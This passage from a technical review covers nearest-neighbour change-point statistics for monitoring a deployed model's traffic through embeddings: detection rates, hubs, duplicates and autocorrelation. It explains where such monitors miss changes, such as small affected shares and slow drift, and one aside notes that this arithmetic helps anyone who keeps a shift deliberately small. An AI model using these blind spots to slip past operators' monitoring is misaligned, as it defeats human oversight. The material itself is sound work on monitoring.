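When Chu and Chen changed the spread of a normal or t-distributed stream, they always reduced it. An increase is probably harder to detect soon after it happens, because D depends on the imbalance between crossing edges in the two directions, and a small newer group has few outgoing edges. With 25 newer observations in a window of 200 and k = 5, up to 875 edges can run from the 175 older observations to a narrow newer group, but at most 125 can run from a wide newer group to the older observations. D's standard deviation is also larger in the first case, because a few observations then receive most of the edges, so D itself differs by less than a factor of seven. Still, the delays in the table are a poor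 guide to how quickly a monitor would detect users asking about a wider range of subjects.

### Changes in correlation alone

Chu and Chen also tested a change that left every mean and variance the same. The correlation between adjacent coordinates rose from 0.3 to 0.68, again in 100 dimensions. Z detected 7% of these changes within 50 observations, W 60%, M 66% and S 68%. The average delays were 92 observations for Z, 66 for W, 45 for M and 44 for S.

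The graph can detect this change because distances vary more among the newer observations. The squared distance between two observations averages 200 whichever side of the change they come from, but its standard deviation is about 31 for two older observations, 37 for one of each and 46 for two newer ones. Nearest neighbours come from the low end of these distributions, so observations from both groups have more of their neighbours among the newer ones. More edges therefore stay within the newer group, which raises W, and the crossing edges become unbalanced, which D detects.

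### When classical tests do better

Hotelling's T² test compares two means after allowing for the covariance of the data. For normal data with a constant covariance, it is the most powerful test in large samples. The generalized likelihood ratio test compares how well one normal distribution fits all the data with how well two separate ones do, so it also responds to changes in spread. Chu and Chen ran both tests over the same candidate splits as the graph statistics. They set every threshold by simulation for an ARL of 2,000. The change came 200 observations into monitoring. The table gives the percentage of changes each method detected within 50 observations.

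| Data and change | Dimensions | Hotelling | Likelihood ratio | Z | W | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean and spread | 10 | 2 | 34 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9 | 17 | 83 | 81 |
| | 500 | 0 | 100 | 12 | 14 | 98 | 98 |
| | 1,000 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 78 | 79 |
| Log-normal, mean parameter | 10 | 82 | 6 | 43 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| | 100 | 32 | 9 | 37 | 86 | 81 | 85 |
| | 1,000 | 13 | 5 | 21 | 74 | 64 | 71 |
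| Heavy-tailed (t), mean and spread | 10 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| | 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 13 | 64 | 67 |

Chu and Chen chose a different size of change for each row, so the figures can be compared only within a row. The likelihood ratio was the best method for normal data in up to 500 dimensions. At 500, S and M detected almost as many changes and were faster, with average delays of about 23 observations, compared with 30 for the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio did much worse at 1,000 dimensions, perhaps partly because the change in spread was smaller in that row.

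Chen had earlier compared Z with Hotelling's test on shifts in the mean alone, counting detections within 100 observations. For normal data in 10 dimensions, Hotelling's test detected 69% of the shifts and Z with k = 5 detected 15%. In 100 dimensions, Z detected 81% and Hotelling's test detected 63%.

The two papers report opposite results on log-normal data in 10 dimensions. Chen found that Z detected 95% of changes and Hotelling's test detected 34%, whereas Chu and Chen found that Hotelling's test detected 82% and Z detected 43%. The results probably differ because Chen allowed far fewer false alarms. Log-normal data contain occasional extreme values, so Hotelling's test can need a very high threshold to keep false alarms rare.

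An operator who monitors ten well-behaved summary figures would therefore often do better with a classical test. The graph statistics are more useful when the data have hundreds of dimensions or when nobody knows what kind of change to expect.

### How many neighbours?

In Chen's comparison, the detection rate also depended strongly on k. For normal data in 100 dimensions, Z detected 21% of the changes with k = 1, 55% with k = 3 and 81% with k = 5. When Chen tried more values, the detection rate rose with k, stayed level over a wide range and then fell. The curve had nearly the same shape in 10 dimensions as in 10,000, so an operator doesn't need to retune k for a longer embedding. Chen suggests a value just before the curve levels off, which saves computation, or a smaller one if only large changes matter.

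*Graph-based Change Point Detection for Functional Data* (2025), which studies observations that are whole curves, gives an intuitive argument for using more edges, since clusters may be easier to see in a denser graph. There is also theoretical support from Bhattacharya (2015), who proved in *Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs* that the test's power increases with k for small changes in low dimensions. That result holds k fixed while the sample grows without limit, so it doesn't conflict with the fall Chen saw in a window of 50, where a large k links observations that have little in common.

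The choice of distance can matter more than k. Chu and Chen simulated streams of networks with 20 nodes, in which half of the nodes changed their number of connections at random. With a distance based on the number of differing connections, W detected 1% of the changes within 50 observations. When they also adjusted the distance for the total number of connections, W detected 64%. For a different change, in which ten nodes gained connections, the same adjustment reduced W's detection rate from 57% to 4%. S was less sensitive to the choice of distance, detecting 65% to 78% of the changes in the first case and 65% to 71% in the second.

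### When only part of the traffic changes

In all of these simulations, every observation after the change came from the new distribution. A fault in a deployed model may affect only a small share e of the traffic. If the affected observations have density q and the rest still have density f, the newer group has density

g = (1 − e)f + eq.

Putting this into the formula given earlier for the share of edges that cross, and subtracting the result from the share expected by chance, gives the deficit

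2λ₁²λ₂² e² ∫ (q − f)²/(f + λ₂e(q − f)) dx,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the older and newer groups' shares of the window. When e is small, the denominator is close to f, so the deficit is proportional to e². A tenth of the share gives a hundredth of the signal. This is because an affected observation adds to the evidence only if it finds other affected observations nearby. With a tenth of the share, there are a tenth as many affected observations, and each has a tenth as many others to find.

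Lengthening the window improves detection only slowly. The deficit in edges grows in proportion to the number of observations n, while its standard deviation grows like √n, so Z is proportional to e²√n. If the share e falls to a tenth of its value, the operator needs a window 10,000 times as long to reach the same Z.

The square law assumes that affected and ordinary observations overlap. If the affected ones form a separate cluster, as English answers containing Thai characters might, all their nearest neighbours are affected too, provided that the window contains more than k of them. The deficit is then

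2λ₁²λ₂e/(1 − λ₂e),

which is almost proportional to e. A tenth of the share then requires a window 100 times as long.

The next table applies these formulas to the routing bug described earlier, which affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its worst. It gives the number of requests needed for an expected Z of 4 when they are split into equal halves, with k = 5 and an average of two mutual neighbours per observation. For the middle column, we assume one-dimensional normal data in which the affected requests move by one standard deviation. The last column gives the number needed to detect the same shift, at four standard errors, by comparing the averages of the older and newer halves.

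| Share affected | Separate cluster | Overlapping, Z | Overlapping, comparison of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 600 | 74,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.8% | 280,000 | 6 billion | 1 million |

At a million requests a day, 280,000 requests take nearly seven hours to arrive, and 6 billion take more than 16 years. A comparison of averages needs one day for the same fault, because the average moves in proportion to e and not to its square. These are rough calculations, and nobody has measured how far a real routing bug moves the embeddings. They do strengthen the case made earlier for averaging embeddings within batches. (The same arithmetic helps anyone who deliberately keeps a shift small.)

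### How small a change can the graph detect?

Bhattacharya's main result is that, in up to eight dimensions, the smallest difference a nearest-neighbour test can detect shrinks like N^(−1/4), where N is the total sample size. Halving it therefore takes sixteen times as much data. This matches the square law, since e²√N stays constant when e shrinks like N^(−1/4). For standard parametric tests, the smallest detectable difference shrinks like N^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as much data. A companion paper, *A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (2015), analyses the efficiency of graph-based tests more generally and implies that those based on geometric graphs do no better than chance for differences as small as N^(−1/2).

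From nine dimensions upwards, the size of change that can be detected depends on the direction of the change. Bhattacharya's version of the test counts only the edges that run from the older group to the newer one. For normal data with the same variance in every direction, this test can detect an increase in variance of order N^(−1/2 + 2/d), where d is the dimension, which approaches the parametric rate of N^(−1/2) as d grows. The smallest detectable decrease in variance is of order N^(−2/d). Halving it therefore takes 2^(d/2) times as much data, which is about 1,000 times in 20 dimensions and 10¹⁵ times in 100.

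Decreases are hard to detect because a narrower newer group receives more edges from the older one, whereas the test signals a change when there are too few such edges. For decreases between the two limits, the detection rate falls towards zero as the sample grows. An operator can avoid this failure by using S or M.

For a shift in the mean of normal data, Bhattacharya expects the N^(−1/4) rate to hold in every dimension. In simulations with 3,000 observations, Hotelling's test detected nearly all shifts of a given size, while the nearest-neighbour tests missed many of them.

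These rates hold for very large samples in a fixed dimension, so they can't predict delays for a window of 200 points in hundreds of dimensions. Under the N^(−1/4) rate, making the window four times as long should reduce the smallest detectable shift by about 30%, but in Chen's comparison of windows, described earlier, it fell by half.

### Dilution by unchanged coordinates

A change can also be weak because it affects only a few coordinates. Song tested this with the offline crossing-edge scan described earlier. All coordinates were independent before the change. Afterwards, the first five had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, while the rest stayed independent. The scan's power was 0.900 with only those five coordinates, 0.122 with 50 coordinates in total and 0.064 with 200, which is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

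The five coordinates changed in the same way each time, but they made up less and less of the distance. When all coordinates are independent and have the same variance, each contributes equally to the random variation in squared distance, so five coordinates account for 10% of it when there are 50 in total and 2.5% when there are 200. The other coordinates then largely determine which observations are nearest neighbours.

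The same dilution affects mean shifts, though less severely. A shift of Δ adds Δ² to the average squared distance between the groups, while the random variation in squared distance grows like √d. The shift needed for a given detection rate should therefore grow like the fourth root of d, or by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in dimension. Chen's simulations with a window of 50 come close to this. At the best k, the test detected around 80% of shifts of 1.7 in 10 dimensions, 2.7 in 100, 4.5 in 1,000 and 8 in 10,000.

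Extra dimensions make a change easier to detect if the change affects each of them. Song increased the standard deviation of every coordinate by 25% and tested an energy scan, which compares average distances between and within the two groups. Its power rose from 0.190 in five dimensions to 1.000 in 200.

The statistic still has to make use of that signal. In *On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances*, Ghoshal, Banerjee and Ghosh (2025) simulated 50 observations in 200 dimensions and raised the standard deviation of every coordinate by 14% halfway through. The crossing count on a five-nearest-neighbour graph found a change in only a few of 1,000 sequences, and put it in the wrong place. Their own method, which also uses pairwise distances, detected and located the change well. It splits the observations into those before and after a possible change point, then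 compares the average distance between the two groups with the average distance within each group separately.

That method also detects some changes poorly. In another example, half of the coordinates started with a variance of 1 and half with a variance of 3, then every variance changed to 2. The total variance stayed the same, and the method performed poorly with Euclidean distance but very well with the sum of absolute differences between coordinates.

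### Gradual changes

Chen tested the method on gradual changes by shifting the mean a distance of 3 in 1,000 dimensions, in equal steps over a varying number of observations, with L = 200 and k = 5. A detection counted if it came within 100 observations of the start of the change. When the shift took 20 observations, the test detected 64% of the changes, about 80% of its rate for an abrupt shift of the same size. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because fewer of the 100 observations reflected the full shift.

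A deployed model that receives twelve requests a second collects twenty observations in less than two seconds if each observation is one request, and in about 28 minutes if each is a batch of 1,000 requests.

The loss of signal is far greater when drift lasts longer than the window. If the mean moves steadily by a total of Δ over R observations, the averages of the two halves of a window of length L differ by only ΔL/(2R). With L = 200 and R = 2,000, this difference is a twentieth of the full shift. For small shifts, the shortage of crossing edges is proportional to the square of the difference in means, so the signal is about 1/400 of that from an abrupt shift of the same size.

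### Taxi trips from Kennedy Airport

Chu and Chen also tried their statistics on real data, the records of yellow taxi trips that began at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport in 2015. They divided the city into a 30 × 30 grid and counted the drop-offs in each cell every day, so each observation was a vector of 900 counts. They then replayed the days in order.

For June to August, with L = 30 and n0 = 5, the statistics W, S and M raised an alarm on 3 July, at the start of the Independence Day weekend. The estimated start of the change was 29 June. Z raised no alarm all summer. For 21 October to 31 December, with L = 50 and n0 = 8, all four statistics raised alarms just after Thanksgiving, just before Christmas and just before New Year.

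This example demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its accuracy, because nobody knows on which days the pattern of trips really changed. Finding an event that matches an alarm is weak evidence, since a busy city has one for almost any date. Chu and Chen checked the alarms against a heat map of the distances between days, but they had built the graph from the same distances, so the check was not independent.

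The estimated dates also partly depend on the settings. With n0 = 5, the newer group must contain at least five days, so the estimated date for an alarm on 3 July can be no later than 29 June. Similarly, W and M raised their Thanksgiving alarm on 28 November and dated the change to 21 November, the latest date that n0 = 8 allows. In both cases, the holiday itself may have been the change.

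## Do the guarantees hold for embeddings and non-Euclidean data?

Chen's nearest-neighbour test requires only a distance between any two observations and a definite list of nearest neighbours for each one. As long as the observations are exchangeable, the permutation null gives the mean and variance of the edge counts for any graph built from these lists.

The formula for the average run length (ARL) requires further assumptions. No observation's in-degree can exceed some fixed limit, however long the window, and the average numbers of mutual and shared neighbours must converge to fixed values as the window grows. Observations must also be independent over time. Real traffic probably violates independence, but embeddings cause other difficulties even when it holds.

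### Cosine or Euclidean distance

People usually compare text embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Many embedding models return vectors of length 1, and for these

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 2 − 2 cos(x, y).

Among vectors of length 1, the one with the highest cosine similarity to x is also the closest to x in Euclidean distance. The graph depends only on the order of the distances, so both measures give the same edges, statistics and threshold. The curvature of the surface they lie on does not by itself invalidate the guarantees, because the vectors are still points in Euclidean space.

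Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours when vectors vary in length. If the candidates are (3, 0) and (1, 1), the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) under cosine similarity is (3, 0), because it points in the same direction while (1, 1) is 45 degrees away. Under Euclidean distance it is (1, 1), which is 1 unit away rather than 2.

Scaling every vector to length 1 discards the lengths, but the test can still detect some changes in spread. If two independent observations of length 1 come from distributions with mean vectors μ and μ′, the squared distance between them averages 2 − 2μ·μ′. Suppose a model's answers become more alike, so the mean vector grows from length 0.5 to 0.6 in the same direction. The average squared distance is then 1.50 between two older answers, 1.40 between an older and a newer answer, and 1.28 between two newer ones. D detects the same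 pattern in normal data. If the mean vector does not change, all three averages are equal, and the graph can detect the change only through how distances vary around their average.

Other distances do change the graph. As described earlier, Ghoshal and colleagues found that the sum of absolute differences had an advantage over Euclidean distance. It also had this advantage when each of 200 coordinates switched from a normal distribution to a heavy-tailed one with the same mean and variance.

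### The limit on incoming edges

Chen's condition on in-degrees holds for vectors because only a limited number of points can share a nearest neighbour. Suppose a and b both have p as their nearest neighbour. Seen from p, they must be at least 60 degrees apart, since otherwise the one further from p would be closer to the other point than to p. So with k = 1, the in-degree cannot exceed the largest number of directions from a point that are all at least 60 degrees apart. For larger k, the limit is k times that number.

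The number is 6 in the plane, as with the ring of outer points described earlier, and 240 in eight dimensions. An observation in a window of 200 can receive at most 199 edges, so from eight dimensions upwards the geometric limit adds no further restriction. In 768 dimensions, only about 10⁻⁴⁹ of all directions lie within 60 degrees of a given one, so it is possible to choose at least 10⁴⁹ directions with every pair at least 60 degrees apart.

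The theorem remains true in 768 dimensions, but it describes windows that are much longer than that limit, which no operator will ever have. At L = 200, the evidence for the formula comes from simulations, which have to include data with realistic in-degrees.

### Hubs

High-dimensional data tend to have hubs. In many dimensions, two independent observations are usually almost perpendicular when measured from the centre of the data, so the squared distance between them is close to the sum of their squared distances from the centre. An observation slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to every other observation, and it receives edges from all over the data. Removing this hub doesn't help, because the next most central observation becomes a hub instead.

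Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, attribute hubs more generally to uneven density, since an observation's nearest neighbours tend to lie where the data are denser. They measured hubs in 17 combinations of dataset and embedding model, with k = 5.

| Embedding model | Numbers per embedding | In-degree of the top 1%, relative to the average | Observations with no incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
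| VGG16 (images) | 4,096 | 9.8 to 16.6 times | 20% to 31% |
| Inception v3 (images) | 2,048 | 5.7 to 12.9 times | 20% to 28% |
| DINOv2 (images) | 1,024 | 4.4 to 6.5 times | 10% to 14% |
| DINOv3 (images) | 4,096 | 8.0 to 10.1 times | 20% to 26% |
| CLAP (audio) | 1,024 | 4.9 times | 9% |

Without hubs, the third column would be slightly above 2 and the last column below 1%. When Salvy and colleagues scaled their embeddings to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, hubs remained. The in-degree of the top 1% fell from 8.8 to 6.0 times the average, and the share of points with no incoming edges fell from 20% to 12%. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs because no part of the surface is denser than any other, but real embeddings are not spread evenly.

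These figures are for images and audio. For text, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that a vector near the average of all the others becomes a hub, meaning a nearest neighbour of a disproportionately large number of them. Real texts rarely fall in that region, however. An operator can check for hubs in past windows by counting how many vectors have each vector as a nearest neighbour, then computing the skewness of those counts. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) applies the same measure to representations inside language models.

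Chen's simulations already included hubs, because normal data have them too. In very high dimensions, the second observation's distance from the centre contributes 2d to the variance of the squared distance between two normal observations, and the angle between them contributes 4d. An observation's distance from the centre has the same effect on its squared distance to every other observation, so observations nearer the centre tend to receive more edges. By a rough calculation for a window of 200 with k = 5, the top 1% of observations have about ten times the average in-degree, and about a third have no incoming edges. These hubs are as severe as those in most rows of the table, yet in 10,000 dimensions the corrected threshold for Z was within 0.04 of the simulated one.

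So hubs alone don't necessarily make the formula inaccurate. But the hubs in normal data are all of one kind, whereas a hub among prompts might be a vague request that resembles many others and appears in one window but not the next. The formula uses average neighbour rates from the historical sample, and nobody has tested how much such fluctuations affect its accuracy.

Hubs also make D less sensitive to changes in spread. Suppose that one observation in a window of 200 has 60 incoming edges when the average is five. It adds 55²/200, or about 15, to the in-degree variance v, which would be about 5 if edges fell at random. This doubles the standard deviation of R₁ − R₂, so a given imbalance between the groups produces a D half as large.

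### Graphs that resist hubs

In *Cursive*, Chen describes a remedy that Zhu and Chen proposed in 2023. Their graph favours edges between close observations but penalizes observations for having many edges. Using this graph with the statistic S can help detect changes, especially in spread, because more even degrees make R₁ − R₂ less variable. The ARL formulas assume that every observation points to its k nearest neighbours, so an operator using this graph in a live monitor would have to set the threshold by simulation.

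Salvy and colleagues change the distances instead. Let μᵢ be observation i's average distance to its nearest neighbours, and μ̄ the average of all the μᵢ. Their method replaces each distance dᵢⱼ with

dᵢⱼ μ̄/√(μᵢμⱼ),

then recomputes the averages and repeats. After ten rounds, every observation had nearly the same average distance to its neighbours. Across the 17 cases, the in-degree of the top 1% fell from 8.8 to 1.7 times the average, and almost no observation was left without incoming edges. For a window of 200, ten rounds take about 400,000 operations, roughly as many as computing the distances for a new embedding of 768 numbers.

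This rescaling is better suited to evaluating image generators, its original purpose, than to monitoring. When the newer group has a smaller spread, its members become hubs, and D relies on that imbalance. In the earlier example of two normal groups with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the average squared distances ranged from 2.00d within the narrower group to 2.42d within the wider one. Rescaling removes most of the evidence of a difference along with the hubs, because it makes both averages within groups 2.00d and the average between groups 2.009d.

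### Duplicate prompts and cached responses

Chen's theory assumes that no two observations are the same. Identical prompts violate this, and so do cached responses returned to many users.

Suppose 40 of the 200 prompts in a window are identical and k = 5. Each copy has 39 neighbours at distance zero but gets edges to only five of them. If the program always takes the first five copies on its list, each of those five receives an edge from every other copy, so the tie-breaking rule creates five hubs. Breaking ties at random, as suggested earlier, avoids this, but the statistic can then vary between runs on the same window.

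Song describes two alternatives, which Song and Chen developed for offline tests in 2022. One averages the edge counts over all the graphs that the ties allow. The other uses the union of those graphs, which includes every tied edge. For example, suppose that k = 1 and that one older and two newer prompts are identical. The older prompt's edge always crosses between the groups, while each newer prompt's edge crosses in half of the possible graphs. The eight possible graphs have between one and three crossing edges, with an average of two. The union has six edges, four of which cross.

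Averaging gives every observation the same total weight, whereas in the union the 40 copies would contribute 1,560 edges, compared with 800 from the other 160 prompts if those had no ties. The statistic would then depend mostly on when the copies arrived. If copies make up a fixed share of traffic, in-degrees in the union also grow with the window size, so the condition behind the ARL formula fails.

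Deleting the copies would be simpler, but it can hide a real fault. If a cache started sending the same stored apology to a fifth of all users, the apology would appear only once in the window after the copies were deleted. Prompts built from a template, with only a name or date changed, do not produce exact ties, but the name or date may determine which of them are neighbours.

### Changes that the embedding discards

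Song's result on fixed transformations, described earlier, implies that no threshold can help if the embedding model removes the change. In a live monitor of independent observations, the average wait for an alarm after such a change would be about as long as the ARL.

Taking more measurements doesn't help either if the scan uses only a summary of the data that the change doesn't affect. Song simulated sequences of 80 covariance matrices, each of which described how three measurements varied together. Halfway through, the pattern of variation rotated by 22.5 degrees. A scan that used the whole matrix detected 72% of the changes when each matrix came from 12 sets of measurements, and all of them when it came from 40. A second scan used only the eigenvalues, the amounts of variation along the main axes, which a rotation doesn't change. It raised alarms in 5% of sequences with 12 sets per matrix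 and 3% with 40, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

Text embeddings more often weaken a change than remove it. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, compared six ways of turning text into vectors. They sorted newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews into ten clusters and measured how the share of texts in each cluster shifted. They created the shifts in the first two datasets by changing the mix of topics in the posts and of groups mentioned in the comments. Word2Vec, which represents individual words, was consistently insensitive to the shifts. BERT and a method based on word frequencies did well in some cases and badly in others. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models did well throughout, but none of the three was always best.

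All six are now old, and the clustering method differs from a nearest-neighbour test, so the ranking is of little use today. But an operator can still use the same method of comparison, by mixing a known fault into past traffic in varying proportions and seeing which embedding model makes the fault easiest to detect.

Gupta and colleagues also found that sensitivity stopped improving at about 256 numbers per embedding, and suspected that the larger embeddings contained much redundancy. If so, an embedding of 768 numbers may behave like data with far fewer dimensions. This would also affect hubs, which Salvy and colleagues note depend on the effective number of dimensions rather than the length of the vector.

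Replacing the embedding model creates a change-point. Vectors from two models need not lie near each other, even if they have the same number of dimensions, so after the switch the nearest neighbours of new observations would usually be other new observations. In the earlier example with k = 1, four such observations were enough to push Z past 3.73, and a service with twelve requests a second receives four in a third of a second. The alarm would correctly detect a change in the stream, but it would not be evidence that the prompts or the deployed model had changed.

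To avoid this, the operator can run the stored texts in the window through the new model before switching over. With L = 200 this takes only 200 runs, but it requires keeping the texts. The operator also needs to recalculate the threshold from a historical sample embedded with the new model, because the neighbour rates and the skewness correction depend on the model. An outside company that supplies the embeddings might change its model without notice. The operator could detect this by sending the same few texts every hour and comparing the vectors with stored copies.

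### Three alarms or six

For data that are not vectors, someone has to choose a distance. In Chen's study of phone calls, described earlier, one distance gave three alarms and the other gave six.

Let eᵢ and eⱼ be the numbers of caller–receiver pairs on days i and j, and s the number of pairs that appear on both days. The distances are

first distance = eᵢ + eⱼ − 2s,
second distance = (eᵢ + eⱼ − 2s)/√(eᵢeⱼ).

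Suppose two busy days have 40 pairs each, a quiet day has 10, and no pair appears twice. The first distance puts each busy day 80 from the other and 50 from the quiet day, so the quiet day is the nearest neighbour of both. The second puts each busy day 2.0 from the other and 2.5 from the quiet day, so the busy days are each other's nearest neighbours. The first distance therefore tends to make quiet days hubs, while the second tends to group days with similar numbers of calls.

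| Nearby event | Alarm with the first distance | Alarm with the second distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start of autumn term | 23 September | 17 September |
| End of autumn term | 2 January | 6 December |
| Start of spring term | 2 February | 29 January |
| Spring registration deadline | None | 5 March |
| Spring vacation | None | 28 March |
| Deadline for dropping courses | None | 20 April |

Chen also found no significant change in the number of pairs per day between the winter break and the spring term, so the alarms around the start of February probably reflect changes in who was calling whom. Nobody knows whether the three extra alarms were false or marked real changes that the first distance missed. The first distance takes only whole-number values, so ties between neighbours are likely, but Chen's theory assumes there are none.

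Song discusses another analysis of the same university study, in which Dubey and Zheng (2026) used Bluetooth records of which participants were near each other. Their offline scan covered 232 days and 96 people, and used a distance that depends on which pairs met. The scan located a change on 15 December, during finals week. Counting the pairs could miss a change in who met whom, because two days can have the same count with no pairs in common.

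Chu and Chen used simulated six-node networks to compare the graph statistics with a method by Zambon and colleagues, which monitors each network's distances from several reference networks. Before the change, nodes 1 and 4 had one connection each and the other nodes had two. After it, nodes 3 and 6 had one connection each. With L = 50 and a target ARL of 2,000, Z and W detected 92 of 100 changes within 50 observations, and S and M detected 82. The method of Zambon and colleagues detected between 2 and 26, depending on its settings.

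One version of that method used graph edit distance, the cost of turning one network into another, which Chu and Chen describe as applicable when the nodes have no identities. Such a distance cannot detect this change, because swapping the names of nodes 1 and 3, and of nodes 4 and 6, turns the earlier distribution of networks into the later one. If the distance ignored names in these simulations, all of its detections were false alarms. An ARL of 2,000 should produce false alarms within 50 observations in about 2.5% of runs, but with 15 reference networks this version raised alarms in 26%, so its true ARL was probably well below the target. The fairer comparison is with the version that used the same distance as the graph statistics. It detected between 4 and 20 of the 100 changes, still far fewer than the graph statistics did.

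### What the proofs and simulations cover

| Part of the guarantee | Evidence | Does it extend to embeddings? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of the edge counts at one split | Proof | Yes, with any distance and any hubs, if the observations are exchangeable |
| False-alarm rate of a permutation test that repeats the whole search over splits | Proof | Yes, in any dimension, if the treatment of ties ignores time order |
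| ARL formula in very long windows | Proof for independent data without ties | Only in windows far longer than anyone could use |
| Corrected ARL formula for Z with L = 200 | Chen's simulations of normal data in up to 10,000 dimensions | Plausibly, but untested |
| Corrected ARL formulas for W and M with L = 200 | Chu and Chen's simulations of three kinds of data in up to 1,000 dimensions | Plausibly for n0 of 35 or more, but untested |
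| ARL with many duplicates or a hub-resistant graph | None | Unknown |

An operator can fill most of these gaps for a particular service by measuring the ARL on shuffled embeddings, as described earlier, because shuffling keeps the service's own hubs and duplicates. For an ARL of 10,000, a million embeddings from one day are enough, and the run takes about eight minutes on one processor core.

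## Do they hold when traffic is autocorrelated?

The average run length (ARL) formulas for nearest-neighbour tests assume that observations are independent over time. Chen calls this a natural starting point and expects graph methods to stay useful under weak dependence, but gives no ARL for that case. In an autocorrelated stream, observations that arrive close together tend to resemble each other, so they are often nearest neighbours. They usually fall on the same side of a split too, so few edges cross between the groups, and the test raises an alarm even though nothing has changed.

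Suppose that a window of 200 requests contains 40 sessions of five, one after another, and that each request's four nearest neighbours (k = 4) are the other requests in its session. If the window is split between the 20th and 21st sessions, no edges cross the split. Shuffled labels would give 402 crossing edges on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so Z is about 20, compared with a usual threshold of about 4.

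Much weaker dependence also makes false alarms more frequent. With k = 5 and an average of two mutual neighbours, each extra 1% of edges that join observations from the same short burst raises Z by about 0.27 at the middle split. An extra 4% raises Z by about 1, which makes false alarms roughly ten times as frequent according to the ARL formula. An extra 15% brings the average Z up to the threshold.

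Long embeddings make this worse. Suppose each coordinate has a correlation of 0.1 with its previous value, and the coordinates are independent of one another. This reduces the average squared distance between consecutive observations by 10%. The reduction is proportional to the dimension d, while the random variation in squared distance grows only like √d. By a rough calculation for a window of 200, the previous observation is among the five nearest neighbours about 11% of the time in 100 dimensions and 63% of the time in 768, compared with 2.5% for independent data. The average Z rises by about 1 in 100 dimensions and by more than 6 in 768. Real embeddings of 768 numbers may behave like data with fewer dimensions, so the effect on them is probably in between.

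### Sessions, agents and daily cycles

Xie argues that multi-turn conversations, document retrieval, tool use and user feedback make exchangeability hard to justify for language-model traffic. How much each affects a monitor depends on how its timing compares with the length of the monitor's window.

At twelve requests a second, a window of 200 requests covers 17 seconds. If a person takes 30 seconds to read an answer and type a follow-up, about 350 other requests arrive between the two prompts, so they never appear in the same window. An automated agent that calls the model every two seconds contributes eight or nine requests to the window, often sharing much of their text. A program that retries a failed request can send several identical copies within a second or two. Agents and retries are therefore a bigger problem for this monitor than ordinary conversations. But if the operator runs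 a separate monitor for a customer with 1% of the traffic, 200 requests take 29 minutes to arrive, and the window contains whole conversations.

Batching does not remove this dependence. Suppose each session has five requests, one minute apart, and embeddings from the same session have a correlation of 0.3. Batches of 1,000 take 86 seconds to fill, so most sessions contribute to several batches in a row. The averages of consecutive batches have a correlation of about 0.24. The correlation persists because averaging shrinks the variation that the batches share by about the same factor as the independent noise.

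Batches are also more exposed to daily cycles, because a window of 200 batches covers 4.8 hours instead of 17 seconds. Weekly cycles affect slower monitors in the same way. In the taxi study, for example, the newer group behind the July alarm covered Monday to Friday, while the older group included weekends.

An alarm caused by a daily cycle is not false, and neither is the one set off by students arriving in September. An operator who doesn't want an alarm every morning needs a definition of "no change" that allows the usual cycle. Song makes this point about a study of student contacts, where a weekly rhythm can make it invalid to shuffle the days freely even in a term without a change-point.

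### What shuffling does to an autocorrelated sequence

Song measured the effect of shuffling using sequences of 120 normally distributed numbers, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it. The experiment compared averages before and after each candidate split, so it is evidence about permutation calibration but not about the ARL of a graph test.

For each sequence, Song calculated the largest difference, scaled for group size, across the candidate splits, then recalculated it for 199 random rearrangements. When Song shuffled individual observations, the 5% test rejected 488 of 1,000 sequences that contained no shift.

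With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a long sequence of observations has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. Shuffling removes the correlation, so the shuffled sequences show much smaller differences than real sequences with no shift.

Song then cut each sequence into blocks and shuffled the blocks, which keeps most neighbouring observations together. To measure power, Song added 0.85 to the second half of 500 sequences.

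| Unit shuffled | False alarms | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Single observations | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer ways to rearrange the sequence. With blocks of 20, there are only six blocks. One ordering in ten keeps the first three blocks in one half and the last three in the other, which gives the same difference at the middle split as the original order. If the original maximum was at that split, at least 10% of the orderings match it, and the test can't be expected to reject at the 5% level however large the change. This probably explains much of the fall in power.

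### Shuffling blocks of a graph

Chen (2019), in *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency*, adapted block shuffling to offline scans of similarity graphs. The method, called circular block permutation, has three steps:

1. Join the end of the sequence to its beginning and choose a random starting point on the resulting circle.
2. Cut the circle into blocks of length B from that point.
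3. Shuffle the blocks.

The graph itself stays the same. The random starting point gives each observation the same chance of landing at any position.

The method lowers the expected number of crossing edges when many edges join observations that are close in time. Consider an edge between observations g steps apart, where g is less than B. The chance that the cuts put them in different blocks is g/B. If the sequence has q blocks and the split comes after the first a of them, the edge crosses with probability

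(g/B) × 2a(q − a)/(q(q − 1)).

For edges with g of at least B, the factor g/B becomes 1.

In the earlier example with 40 sessions, blocks of five line up with the sessions for one in five starting points. In those rearrangements, no edges cross the middle split. A count of zero, which was 20 standard deviations from the average under ordinary shuffling, therefore occurs about 20% of the time under block shuffling and is not evidence of a change.

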